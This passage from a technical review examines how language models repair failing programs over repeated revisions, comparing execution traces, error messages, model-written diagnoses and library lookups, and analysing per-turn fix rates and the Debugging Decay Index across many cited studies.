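The inequality also doesn't show that a model can use the information in a trace. A reader with unlimited time could work out the whole trace from the program and the failing input, and would learn nothing from being given it. Traces can help models because models make mistakes when they simulate a program. If a model simulates each step correctly 98% of the time, it has about a 36% chance of getting through 50 steps without an error. With a trace, it can look up the values instead. But a long trace can distract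 the model from the few values that matter, so adding text can reduce the amount of usable information.

### Crashes and wrong results

A fault causes a failure only if the faulty line runs and produces a wrong value that affects the result. A crash usually stops the program soon after the value goes wrong, so its error message points close to the fault, whereas an assertion failure appears only at the end.

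Repair rates fit this explanation. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) had seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, write programs for HumanEval and revise failed programs up to four times, with the error message as feedback. The models repaired about 77% of name errors, 66% of syntax errors and 45% of assertion failures.

The error message may be only part of the reason. A program with a misspelled name can have sound logic, while an assertion failure usually means the logic is wrong, and faulty logic is harder to repair whatever the feedback. On the shorter problems in MBPP, the models repaired about 63% of assertion failures when given the same kind of message.

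### Traces compared with fresh samples

Early results for traces were mixed. Haque and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 faulty programs from three collections, along with a failing test and sometimes a trace. Adding the trace clearly helped in only two of the six combinations of model and collection, both with GPT-4. On the third collection, it reduced GPT-4's correct fixes from 458 to 427 out of 579. When the models had to predict the trace themselves, they produced the fewest correct fixes in five of the six combinations.

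On two of the collections, traces tended to be longer when GPT-4's fix failed than when it succeeded. Complicated programs produce longer traces and are also harder to repair, so the length may not have caused the failures. Haque and colleagues got more consistent results when another model shortened the traces first, although that model may also have helped by picking out the values that pointed to the fault.

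Adnan and Kuhn tested traces on failures that ordinary feedback had not resolved. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, wrote programs and revised them up to five times using error messages. Assertion failures made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench, whose tasks use many software libraries, 93% on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench, and all 40 on HumanEval.

The models then had up to six more calls for each remaining assertion failure. In one version, they wrote six separate answers from scratch. In the other, they wrote one new answer and revised it up to five times. When the program failed a visible test, the software returned it with a trace, which gave the values of its variables as comments beside the lines that produced them. The model received traces for either the first failing test or all of them. The table pools the four models, so a task counts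 once for each model that failed it.

| Benchmark | Remaining failures | Repaired by fresh samples | Repaired with one trace | Repaired with all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

On BigCodeBench, revising with one trace repaired 29.5% of the failures, and drawing fresh samples repaired 22.4%. The paper's abstract gives 26.7% for traces, which is still higher than for fresh samples. Of the 299 tasks repaired with traces, the model solved about 96 in its new first answer, before it saw any trace. The revisions solved the other 200 or so, while the five fresh samples after the first solved about 130.

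This advantage may not come entirely from the traces. The revising models also saw the failing input and the expected and actual results, which the models generating fresh samples did not see. Adnan and Kuhn did not test a third group that started again and revised with ordinary error messages. Such a group would also have solved some tasks, because a new first answer gives the model a new program to revise. They also ran each version only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

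The gap between fresh samples and one trace was wider for larger models. On BigCodeBench, fresh samples repaired 26% of the 7B model's remaining failures but only 16% of the 72B model's, while the rate with one trace fell only from 29% to 27%. The larger model had already solved more of the easy tasks. Adnan and Kuhn also suggest that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program again unless it receives new information.

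On LiveCodeBench, fresh samples did slightly better, though the difference of seven tasks could easily be chance. Some of its tests are hidden, and when one fails, the model is told only that it failed. But traces hardly helped with the visible tests either. With ordinary error messages, 27.8% of the programs ended up passing all their visible tests, compared with 28.5% with one trace. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that contest programs often fail because the model chose the wrong algorithm or misread the problem, so a trace shows a program correctly carrying out the wrong plan. This is plausible, but they did not classify the faults to test it.

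Traces had a clearer effect on how the models revised. On BigCodeBench, models resubmitted the program unchanged in 28% of revisions with ordinary feedback and in 8% with one trace. The share of revisions that passed more tests than the previous version rose from 13% to 17%, and the share that passed fewer stayed at 7%. Most of the additional changes therefore didn't increase the number of tests passed.

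Giving the model every failing test's trace worked worse than giving it one, and used more tokens. One trace made each BigCodeBench call about 15% longer, so total token use would fall only if the number of calls dropped by more than 13%. The number dropped by 16%, and total token use fell by 3.9%. This probably overstates the saving from traces, because Adnan and Kuhn had selected tasks on which the ordinary loop used all its calls, and a second run would have finished some of them early even without traces.

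### Diagnoses written by models

A written diagnosis saves the model from having to find the fault itself, but only if the diagnosis is correct. In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, 572 faulty Python programs and let them revise each program once with each of six types of feedback.

| Feedback | Content | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
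| Mixed | The expert, test, minimal and compiler feedback together | 63.6% |
| Expert | A review by a model that can see the correct solution | 62.9% |
| Test | Failing tests, errors and expected results | 57.9% |
| Minimal | A fixed sentence saying that the code is wrong | 53.1% |
| Compiler | Warnings from a tool that reads the code without running it | 49.2% |
| Skilled | A review by a model that can't see the correct solution | 48.8% |

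The two best types of feedback use the correct solution, which someone repairing a real program wouldn't have. Test results did best among the others, but beat the minimal message by only 4.8 points. Dai and colleagues had created some of the faults by altering correct programs. These faults may be easier for a model to spot by reading than mistakes in its own code, which would help explain why the minimal message did so well.

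The skilled reviews did worse than no explanation. In one example, a function call has one argument too many. The test's error message identifies the mismatch, and the model removes the extra argument. The skilled review discusses several other parts of the code, and the model writes a more complicated program that still contains the original error. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the reviews, so these results don't show how a stronger reviewer would do. On faults from real projects, the skilled reviews scored 43.4% and the minimal message 43.5%.

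Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated part of an earlier version of this study with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Test results again ranked first as feedback, followed by the minimal message. GPT-4o scored 60.4% with test results and 57.5% with the minimal message.

They then tested GPT-4o-mini on 50 Java programs with logical faults. It repaired 43 with the minimal message and 41 with test results, a difference too small to mean much. The Java tests only checked whether a condition was true, so their failure messages typically left out the expected and actual values that Python tests often report. This feedback therefore gave the model little more information than that a test had failed.

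A model can also write its own diagnosis before it revises. Arimbur compared three repair prompts on HumanEval, all of which included the error message. The minimal prompt asked only for a corrected function. The second asked the model to explain the fault in one or two sentences first. The third asked for a chain of thought about what the error meant, what caused it and how to fix it. The table shows the percentage of programs wrong at turn 0 that were repaired within two revision turns, calculated from the published pass rates.

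| Model | Minimal prompt | Short explanation first | Chain of thought first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 64% | 77% |

The differences are large for the two bigger models, but the results are noisy. Arimbur generated new first answers for each repair prompt, and Llama 3.3 70B's score at turn 0, before it had seen the repair prompt, ranged from 81.1% to 84.1%, even though the settings were meant to make it give the same answer every time. With the same minimal prompt, the model repaired 46% of its wrong programs within two revisions in the study's main experiment, but 35% here.

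Even 46% is well below the 77% for chain of thought, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But each percentage for the two bigger models is based on only 17 to 31 wrong programs. For the 8B model, the best and worst prompts differ by three programs.

A debugger lets a model check its diagnosis against the running program. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *InspectCoder* (2025), one model pauses the program at lines it chooses, inspects particular values and can try a change before editing the code. It then reports the cause to another model, which writes the repair. Wang and colleagues tested this on programs that Qwen2.5-Max had got wrong, allowing up to five repairs for each.

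| Method | BigCodeBench failures repaired (of 607) | LiveCodeBench failures repaired (of 151) |
|---|---|---|
| Revise directly | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| Explain the code line by line first | 57.0% | 5.3% |
| Imagine the trace first | 58.3% | 6.6% |
| Read recorded values (best version) | 64.6% | 8.0% |
| Choose values with a debugger | 67.9% | 12.6% |

On BigCodeBench, most of the improvement came from making the model explain the code before changing it. Giving it real values from the run added another 8 to 11 points. On LiveCodeBench, the debugger led to 19 repairs, compared with 12 for the best recorded traces. Wang and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 60%, which makes a difference of seven repairs look large.

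### Information from outside the run

Some faults come from missing knowledge. If a model calls a library function that doesn't exist, an error message can identify the bad call, but a trace of the program won't show which function to use instead.

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) separated these two kinds of information in 50 small text games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands and had up to four attempts. In one game, it planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open, so the second command failed. The basic feedback was that this command was not allowed. A fuller version also gave the command's exact location and text. The fullest version added a list of up to 12 commands allowed at that point, including the right one for taking the spork.

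With the basic message, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 14 of the 50 games. Adding the location and text of the failed command raised this to 18, and also adding the list of valid repairs raised it to 36. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8, 9 and 29 games with the same three messages. Ordinary sentences worked about as well as a structured record of the same information. Program tests can rarely list the valid repairs, so the result is stronger evidence that narrowing the options helps than that coding would improve.

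When a program depends on a large library, software can look up the missing information. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge*, tried this with ROOT, a C++ framework for analysing particle-physics data. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro revise each of 113 failed programs up to five times. In one version, the model received the raw error output, while in the other, a second model read the error and could request up to three relevant pieces of ROOT's code.

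After the first revision, 38.1% of the programs passed when the model was given raw errors, and 46.0% passed with the lookup system. After five revisions, 59.3% (67 programs) passed with raw errors and 77.9% (88 programs) with the lookup system. The model repaired 26 programs only with the lookup system and five only with raw errors. Both versions started from the same programs and error messages, so differences at turn 0 can't explain the gap.

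Sun and colleagues removed the lookup and the second model's decision about how to proceed together, so some of the gain may have come from that decision. The check was also weaker than a set of tests, because it required only that the program run to the end with acceptable output, which a model judged in unclear cases. On 85 of the tasks, a model compared the final programs with reference solutions and passed 56 from the lookup system and 44 from the system given raw errors.

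### Failure despite exact feedback

A model that always receives a complete and correct account of its errors should eventually succeed if imprecise feedback is the only obstacle. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, using writing tasks whose requirements software can check exactly. One type asked for a text with an exact number of words that also contained certain phrases. After each draft, the software reported the current and required word counts, how many words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. Other tasks required particular words in particular positions, or combined a fixed number of sentences with forbidden words or length limits.

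Nineteen models could each revise their answers up to eight times per task. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%, so the strongest models almost always succeeded with exact feedback. Larger models didn't always do better, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8% and Qwen3 32B averaged 56.0%.

Worse first drafts don't fully explain the weaker models' failures. When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B revised the same drafts, all written by GLM, Llama succeeded on 85.4% of the word-count tasks and GLM on 8.3%. Jiang and colleagues also gave models fixed texts and varied only the number of words to add or remove. Each model responded in its own consistent way. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged for requests ranging from removing 10 words to adding 20.

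Some models are particularly bad at counting words, so these success rates don't carry over to code. The feedback measured the error exactly but, like an assertion failure, left the model to decide what to change.

In 79% to 90% of the failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model repeated an earlier draft exactly. Models that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were less likely to succeed later, even after Jiang and colleagues adjusted for how far the current draft was from the target.

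Earlier drafts and feedback remained in the conversation, which might have encouraged the repetition. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took word-count runs that had begun to repeat and deleted everything except the task, the current draft and its feedback. Llama 3.1 8B then became 42 percentage points more likely to write a new draft at the next revision, and GLM-4 9B became 49 points more likely. Llama's final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%, and GLM-4's by only 5 points, to 8.3%, because most of the new drafts led to other wrong answers.

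## How many errors each turn corrects

In the CodeI/O++ study, the first revision corrected about 10% of the wrong predictions. Models that repair their own programs often correct a larger share of their errors in the first revision. Across seven models that Arimbur tested, the first revision corrected 34% of the failed programs on one benchmark and 45% on another. By the fourth revision, both rates had fallen below 4%.

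### Counts for seven models

Arimbur lists how many of the 164 problems in HumanEval each model first solved at each turn. Dividing that number by the number still unsolved before that turn gives the fix rate. For example, Llama 3.3 70B solved 136 problems at turn 0, leaving 28 unsolved.

| Revision turn | Still failing before it | Fixed | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 11 | 11 ÷ 28 = 39% |
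| 2 | 28 − 11 = 17 | 2 | 2 ÷ 17 = 12% |
| 3 | 17 − 2 = 15 | 3 | 3 ÷ 15 = 20% |
| 4 | 15 − 3 = 12 | 1 | 1 ÷ 12 = 8% |

Eleven problems remained unsolved. The same calculation for all seven models gives these results, with the number of programs fixed followed by the fix rate.

| Model | Failed at turn 0 | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 10 (19%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) | 38 |
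| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 11 (39%) | 2 (12%) | 3 (20%) | 1 (8%) | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 | 15 (38%) | 4 (16%) | 3 (14%) | 1 (6%) | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21 | 7 (33%) | 2 (14%) | 2 (17%) | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen3 32B | 20 | 4 (20%) | 3 (19%) | 1 (8%) | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 15 (68%) | 0 | 1 (14%) | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44 | 16 (36%) | 6 (21%) | 5 (23%) | 1 (6%) | 16 |
| All seven | 229 | 78 (34%) | 21 (14%) | 16 (12%) | 4 (4%) | 110 |

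The later rates for individual models are based on very few programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 14% at turn 3 is one program out of seven. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rises from 12% at turn 2 to 20% at turn 3 because it repaired three programs instead of two, and slightly fewer programs remained. If the 15 programs remaining at turn 3 were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the 20% would run from about 4% to 48%.

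The totals across the seven models are steadier, although all the models attempted the same problems, so a problem that no model solved counts as seven failures. The totals fall steeply after the first revision, change little between the second and third, and fall again at the fourth. Late repairs do happen, as when Llama 3.1 8B had its only success at turn 3 on a problem where its three earlier programs had all failed assertions.

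Arimbur reports MBPP results as percentages. The benchmark version has 257 problems, so each percentage corresponds to one whole number of problems. Llama 3.3 70B solved 67.7% (174 problems) at turn 0 and 86.4% (222 problems) after the first revision. It therefore fixed 48 of its 83 initial failures, or 58%.

| Model | Failed at turn 0 | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
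| Llama 3.1 8B | 114 | 29 (25%) | 7 (8%) | 3 (4%) | 2 (3%) | 73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83 | 48 (58%) | 8 (23%) | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) | 24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89 | 31 (35%) | 8 (14%) | 6 (12%) | 1 (2%) | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72 | 35 (49%) | 8 (22%) | 8 (28%) | 2 (10%) | 19 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75 | 28 (37%) | 10 (21%) | 6 (16%) | 1 (3%) | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 59 (63%) | 13 (38%) | 4 (19%) | 1 (6%) | 16 |
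| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 48 (56%) | 10 (26%) | 8 (29%) | 0 | 20 |
| All seven | 612 | 278 (45%) | 64 (19%) | 36 (13%) | 9 (4%) | 225 |

The first revision fixed more errors on MBPP than on HumanEval, but by the third and fourth revisions the totals were almost the same. At the fourth revision, the models needed 26 calls per repair on MBPP and about 29 on HumanEval, up from two or three at the first.

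### Reading a cumulative curve

Many papers publish only cumulative success. If C(t) is the percentage of tasks solved by turn t, and the loop leaves passing answers alone, then

fix rate at turn t = (C(t) − C(t − 1)) ÷ (100 − C(t − 1))

The division matters because a cumulative curve flattens even when a model remains equally good at repair. Suppose 100 programs fail and each revision fixes 20% of those still failing. The first four revisions then fix 20, 16, about 13 and about 10 programs. The number fixed falls only because fewer failing programs remain.

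In Arimbur's HumanEval results, the number of programs repaired per revision fell much faster than it would have at a constant repair rate. If the models had kept fixing 34% of the remaining failures, they would have repaired about 186 of the 229 programs in four revisions, but they repaired only 119.

Another common summary is the share of the total gain that comes from the early turns. Arimbur reports that two revisions produced 76% to 95% of the improvement from four revisions. This share can be high even when most errors remain. On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B made 14 of its 16 repairs (88%) in the first two turns, but 38 of its 54 failed programs never passed.

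### Ten revisions with different repair tools

In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) let repair loops run for up to ten revisions. They tested four published tools and a basic loop that imitates a person sending errors back to a chatbot. Each ran with three inexpensive models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-4o mini. Depending on the tool, the task was to write programs, write tests or translate code into another programming language.

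Their table gives the percentage increase in completed tasks over the previous turn, averaged across the models. The last column below compounds those averages to estimate the share of the ten-turn improvement that occurred by turn 3. The estimate is approximate because averaged ratios don't compound exactly.

| Tool and task | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Share of gain by turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
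| Basic loop, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 77% |
| INTERVENOR, writing programs | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 67% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 94% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, writing programs | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 91% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 97% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 96% |

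Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three to four revisions bring most of the achievable gain. That holds well for four of the six rows. With the basic loop, revisions after the third still raised the number of completed tasks by about a quarter. INTERVENOR made about a third of its improvement after turn 3, though its total improvement was only about 15%. Kiecker and colleagues didn't repeat every run, so a difference of a percent or two could be chance.

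These percentages measure the relative increase in tasks solved, not the share of failures fixed. A tool that goes from solving 10% of tasks to 13% shows a 30% increase after fixing about 3% of its failures, while one that goes from 90% to 93% shows only about a 3% increase after fixing 30% of them. The table can therefore make a tool that solved many tasks at turn 0 appear to repair very little.

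The 871% increase came from a change in the first prompt. OpenCodeInterpreter normally includes the tests in that prompt. Kiecker and colleagues also ran a version that left them out, so the model first received information about them in the feedback on its failed program. On average, almost ten times as many programs passed after that feedback as before it. An average increase this large is possible only if at least one of the models started with about 10% or fewer of its programs passing.

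Missing function names probably explain much of this. The programs came from MBPP, whose descriptions don't name the function, while its tests call it by name. Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025), in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*, had the same problem with their system PyCapsule, which normally takes the name from a test and gives it to the model. When they turned this feature off, the success rate on MBPP fell from 80.7% to 17.3%. They examined the failures and found that the model had made up names that didn't match the tests, so even sound programs failed.

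When the first prompt leaves out the tests, the first revision corrects for that omission. With the tests included, OpenCodeInterpreter's first revision added only 4.6%. After the first few turns, the versions with and without tests in the first prompt behaved similarly. A high fix rate at turn 1 may therefore mean that the model is good at repair, or that the feedback supplied requirements missing from the prompt.

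Kiecker and colleagues also found that the same tool produced curves of similar shape with different models, even when the models started far apart. With LDB, Qwen began near 30% and Gemma near 85%, and both levelled off at about the same point. The researchers infer that the design of the loop and its feedback affects repair more than the model does. They tested only three inexpensive models, so the study can't show whether this holds for much stronger ones.

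### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to describe the decline with a formula. They ran 18 models on HumanEval with up to five revisions and fitted an exponential curve to each model's results:

E(t) = E0 · exp(−λt)

Here E(t) is the model's effectiveness at turn t, and E0 is its effectiveness at turn 0. Each turn multiplies effectiveness by the same factor, exp(−λ), so a larger decay rate λ makes it fall faster.

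The measure of effectiveness comes from Adnan and colleagues' work on PyCapsule. At turn 0, it is the share of all problems the model solves at its first attempt, and at every revision turn, it is the fix rate.

Two quantities follow from the curve. The half-life, ln 2 ÷ λ, is the number of turns in which effectiveness halves. The number of turns after which a model has lost θ percent of its initial effectiveness is

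t(θ) = ln(100 ÷ (100 − θ)) ÷ λ

Adnan and Kuhn round this up to a whole turn and use the result to decide when a model should abandon its program and start again.

For Llama 3.1 8B, their table lists E0 as 56.7% and λ as 1.1142. Since exp(−1.1142) is 0.33, each turn should be about a third as effective as the one before. The half-life is 0.693 ÷ 1.1142, or 0.62 turns. Effectiveness falls by 80% after ln 5 ÷ 1.1142, or 1.44 turns, which rounds up to 2, and by 99% after 4.13 turns, which rounds up to 5.

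The curve also predicts the fix rates, which Arimbur's counts for the same model and benchmark can test.

| Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the curve | 18.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Calculated from Arimbur's counts | 18.5% | 9.1% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

The match at turn 1 is close, and later turns differ by one or two programs. The curve fits the data it came from less closely. In Adnan and Kuhn's own run, the model failed 71 problems at turn 0. The curve implies about 18 repairs over five revisions, but the reported final score of 72.6% implies 26. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the same calculation gives a final score of 94.3%, close to the reported 94.2%.

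Adnan and Kuhn rate both of these fits "excellent", their label for an R² of 0.9 or higher. R² is the share of the variation in the results that the curve explains. The value at turn 0 makes a high R² easier to reach. For Llama, that value is 57%, far above any of its fix rates, so a curve that starts high and drops close to zero explains most of the variation even if it misses a third of the repairs.

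Starting the curve at turn 0 causes a further problem, because writing a program and repairing a failed one are different tasks. Suppose two models both fix 20% of their failures at the first revision, but one solved 40% of the problems at turn 0 and the other 80%. A curve through each model's two points gives a λ of ln 2 (0.69) for the first and ln 4 (1.39) for the second. The second model appears to lose its debugging ability twice as fast, although both fixed the same share of their failures.

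Each curve is also based on at most six points. Adnan and Kuhn leave out turns that solved nothing, even though those turns are among the clearest signs that repair has stopped working. Applying that rule to Gemini 2.5 Flash's HumanEval results in Arimbur's study would remove two turns and leave three points (87%, 68% and 14%), the minimum in the pseudocode published with *The Debugging Decay Index*.

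Of the 18 models, 13 had excellent fits, one had a good fit and three (Llama 2 7B, CodeLlama 7B and GPT-4) had poor ones. GPT-4 had failed only 16 problems at turn 0, so a single repair could move its fix rate by six points or more. Adnan and colleagues reported R² values close to 1 for the same version of GPT-4, but they plotted mean effectiveness, and averaging smooths out much of the irregularity.

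The remaining model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repaired its programs best but is the only one without a decay rate. It failed ten problems at turn 0 and solved them all in essentially two attempts, which left too few points to fit a curve.

Some published values of λ also differ between the text and the table. For Codestral 22B, λ is 0.375 in the text and 0.3388 in the table. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, it is 0.330 in the text and 0.4737 in the table. DeepSeek-Coder therefore loses its effectiveness more slowly than Codestral according to the text, with a half-life of 2.1 turns, but faster according to the table, with a half-life of 1.5 turns. For Phi-4, the text gives both 0.76 and 0.711, and the table gives 0.7680.

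These problems weaken the formula more than the general finding. In the journal version of the paper, *Measuring and mitigating debugging effectiveness decay in code language models*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) estimate that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts. Arimbur's totals show a similar fall without using turn 0, with the fix rate dropping by 64% on HumanEval and 71% on MBPP between the first and third revisions. An exponential curve summarizes this decline reasonably well, but there are too few turns to show that the decline is exponential.

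The same pattern appears in longer runs. Adnan and Kuhn cite an experiment in which LDB made up to 20 attempts on HumanEval. The last 15 together improved the result by only 2.4%.

### Repairs that don't correct the logic

Some programs fail because the software that runs them does not separate the code from the model's explanation around it. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 73% of the HumanEval problems at turn 0, fewer than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Arimbur attributes this partly to reasoning text that was sometimes left in with the code. A revision that omits this text counts as a repair, even if the program is otherwise the same.

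Qwen3 32B shows how much this can distort a fix rate. Arimbur ran it with its reasoning mode off and then on.

| Qwen3 32B on HumanEval | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at turn 0 | 87.8% | 75.0% |
| Failures repaired in four revisions | 8 of 20 (40%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Solved in the end | 92.7% | 89.0% |

With reasoning on, the model repaired a larger share of its failures but finished with a lower score than with reasoning off. Many of the failures were easy to repair because they were syntax errors caused by reasoning text in the code. Arimbur attributes the 18 problems that remained unsolved to errors in the connection to the model or to further trouble extracting the code. Those failures are therefore weak evidence of whether the model could correct faulty logic.

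False passes can also inflate the fix rates, because Arimbur used the same tests to guide the revisions and to score them.

The decline still appears when programs are scored on separate tests. Kiecker and colleagues scored LDB's translations on a full set of held-out tests after every revision. The number of correct programs rose by 31.7% at the first revision and by only 1.5% at the second.

HumanEval and MBPP are also too easy to measure how well models of late 2026 repair programs. Arimbur describes them as relatively easy by 2025 standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had only ten HumanEval programs to repair, and a stronger model would have even fewer.

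### Harder tasks

On harder programming problems, models often correct a smaller share of their errors from the start. Arimbur gave four of the models 50 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, again with up to four revisions.

| Model | Failures repaired on HumanEval | Failures repaired on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 54 (30%) | 1 of 45 (2%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 23 of 40 (58%) | 4 of 47 (9%) |
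| Qwen3 32B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 1 of 46 (2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 of 22 (73%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |

The gains on LiveCodeBench are large relative to the starting scores, but the fix rates don't support Arimbur's suggestion that repair may therefore work well on harder benchmarks. Scout more than doubled its score because it had solved only three problems at turn 0, and it still failed 43 of the 50 after all its revisions. Flash's eight repairs may also include easy ones, since Arimbur attributes its score of zero at turn 0 partly to the way contest programs have to read input and print output.

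*FindStatBench* (2026), a benchmark of combinatorics programs, reports a similar result for one revision. When a program by Qwen3-235B failed the public examples, the model received the failing inputs with the expected and actual results. The benchmark then scored programs on hidden examples. The share of tasks solved rose from 37.8% to 42.7%, a net gain of 115 tasks, or about 8% of those that had failed at turn 0.

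Models can do much better when the feedback includes what the user wants. In *Asuka-Bench*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to build 50 websites from deliberately vague requests. Each model worked inside an agent framework, software that lets it edit files and run commands. A second model then used the site in a browser and checked it against requirements that the first model had never seen. The first model received a description of the failures and could revise the site twice.

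Wang and colleagues report fix rates for the benchmark's 784 separate checks. They call revision turn 1 the second round.

| Model and framework | Fix rate, turn 1 | Fix rate, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Claude Code | 68.7% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 67.9% | 52.2% |
| Kimi K2.6, OpenHands | 66.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenHands | 61.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, Claude Code | 44.4% | 31.4% |
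| Seed 2.0 Pro, Claude Code | 35.7% | 35.4% |

The rate fell in all 13 reported combinations, from an average of 55% to 43%. That is a drop of about a fifth, whereas Arimbur's totals fell by more than half between the same two turns.

The vague requests explain part of the high rate at turn 1. Wang and colleagues also gave six models the full requirements and a single attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.1% this way. When it started from the vague request, it scored 55.7% at first and 82.4% after one revision. Knowing the requirements from the start was therefore worth 12.4 of the 26.7 points that the first revision added. The other 14.3 points can't come simply from learning what the user wanted.

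The fix rates also depend on which failures count. If a basic feature fails, the software skips the checks that depend on it and leaves them out of the fix rate. For four of the models, Wang and colleagues compared this with a procedure that ran every check and reported every failure. The average fix rates under that procedure were 39% at the first revision and 30% at the second, compared with 50% and 37% when the software skipped dependent checks. Part of the difference may come from better feedback when checks are skipped, since a shorter list of failures directs the model to the faults that cause the others.

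Wang and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 continue for seven revisions. It had completed 46% of the 50 websites after two revisions and all of them by the seventh. They ran this longer test on only this model, which they chose because it was among the strongest.

Long repair loops also help when models translate scientific programs. *More with Less* (2026) had three models convert programs between systems for running code on many processors at once, with up to nine repairs. In the hardest direction, from OpenMP to SYCL, no model got more than 12.5% of the programs right at turn 0. After nine repairs, the three models reached 58.3%, 75.0% and 79.2%. Between 55% and 77% of the programs that failed at first eventually passed.

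A modest fix rate can produce such results if it holds over many turns. Correcting 8% of the remaining failures at each turn fixes just over half of the initial failures in nine turns, and correcting 15% fixes about three-quarters. *More with Less* describes the climb as steady, which suggests that the fix rate didn't collapse after two or three turns as it did on HumanEval.

Not every difficult task behaves this way. In *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026), which allowed three revisions, GPT-5 mini's success rate rose by 13.5%, but weaker models made most of their repairs in the first two revisions and gained little or nothing from the third. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* compared GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four benchmarks and found that whether a failed program was fixed depended overwhelmingly on the task. The fix rate on one benchmark therefore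 doesn't reliably predict how many revisions another kind of task will need.

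## Why later turns correct less

A model's fix rate can fall from turn to turn even if the model never gets worse at repair. It corrects the easy errors first, so the errors left for later turns are harder. The rate also falls because a model that can see its failed program often writes nearly the same program again. Since both causes lower the fix rate, the rate alone rarely shows how much each contributes.

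### Easy errors leave the pool

Suppose 100 programs fail at turn 0. Forty contain slips, and the model has a 60% chance per turn of repairing each one. The other 60 come from a misunderstanding of the task, and the model has only a 2% chance per turn of repairing each one. Both chances stay the same from turn to turn.

| Revision turn | Slips left | Misunderstandings left | Expected repairs | Fix rate |
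|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 25.2 | 25% |
| 2 | 16 | 58.8 | 10.8 | 14% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 57.6 | 5.0 | 8% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 56.5 | 2.7 | 5% |

Slips make up 40% of the failures before the first revision, 21% before the second and 10% before the third. The fix rate falls along with the share of slips and eventually settles near 2%.

Real programs don't fall into two neat groups. A Beta distribution describes a continuous range of repair chances between 0 and 1, with two numbers, a and b, that set its shape. Its average is a ÷ (a + b), which is the fix rate at revision turn 1. Each failed revision is evidence that a program is hard to repair, and the rules of probability turn this evidence into an addition of 1 to b. The programs still wrong before turn t have been through t − 1 failed revisions, so

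fix rate at turn t = a ÷ (a + b + t − 1)

With a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the first revision fixes 25% (0.5 ÷ 2) and the second fixes 17% (0.5 ÷ 3). The table compares this with an exponential curve that has the same first two rates. The Debugging Decay Index also uses an exponential curve.

| Fix rate | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
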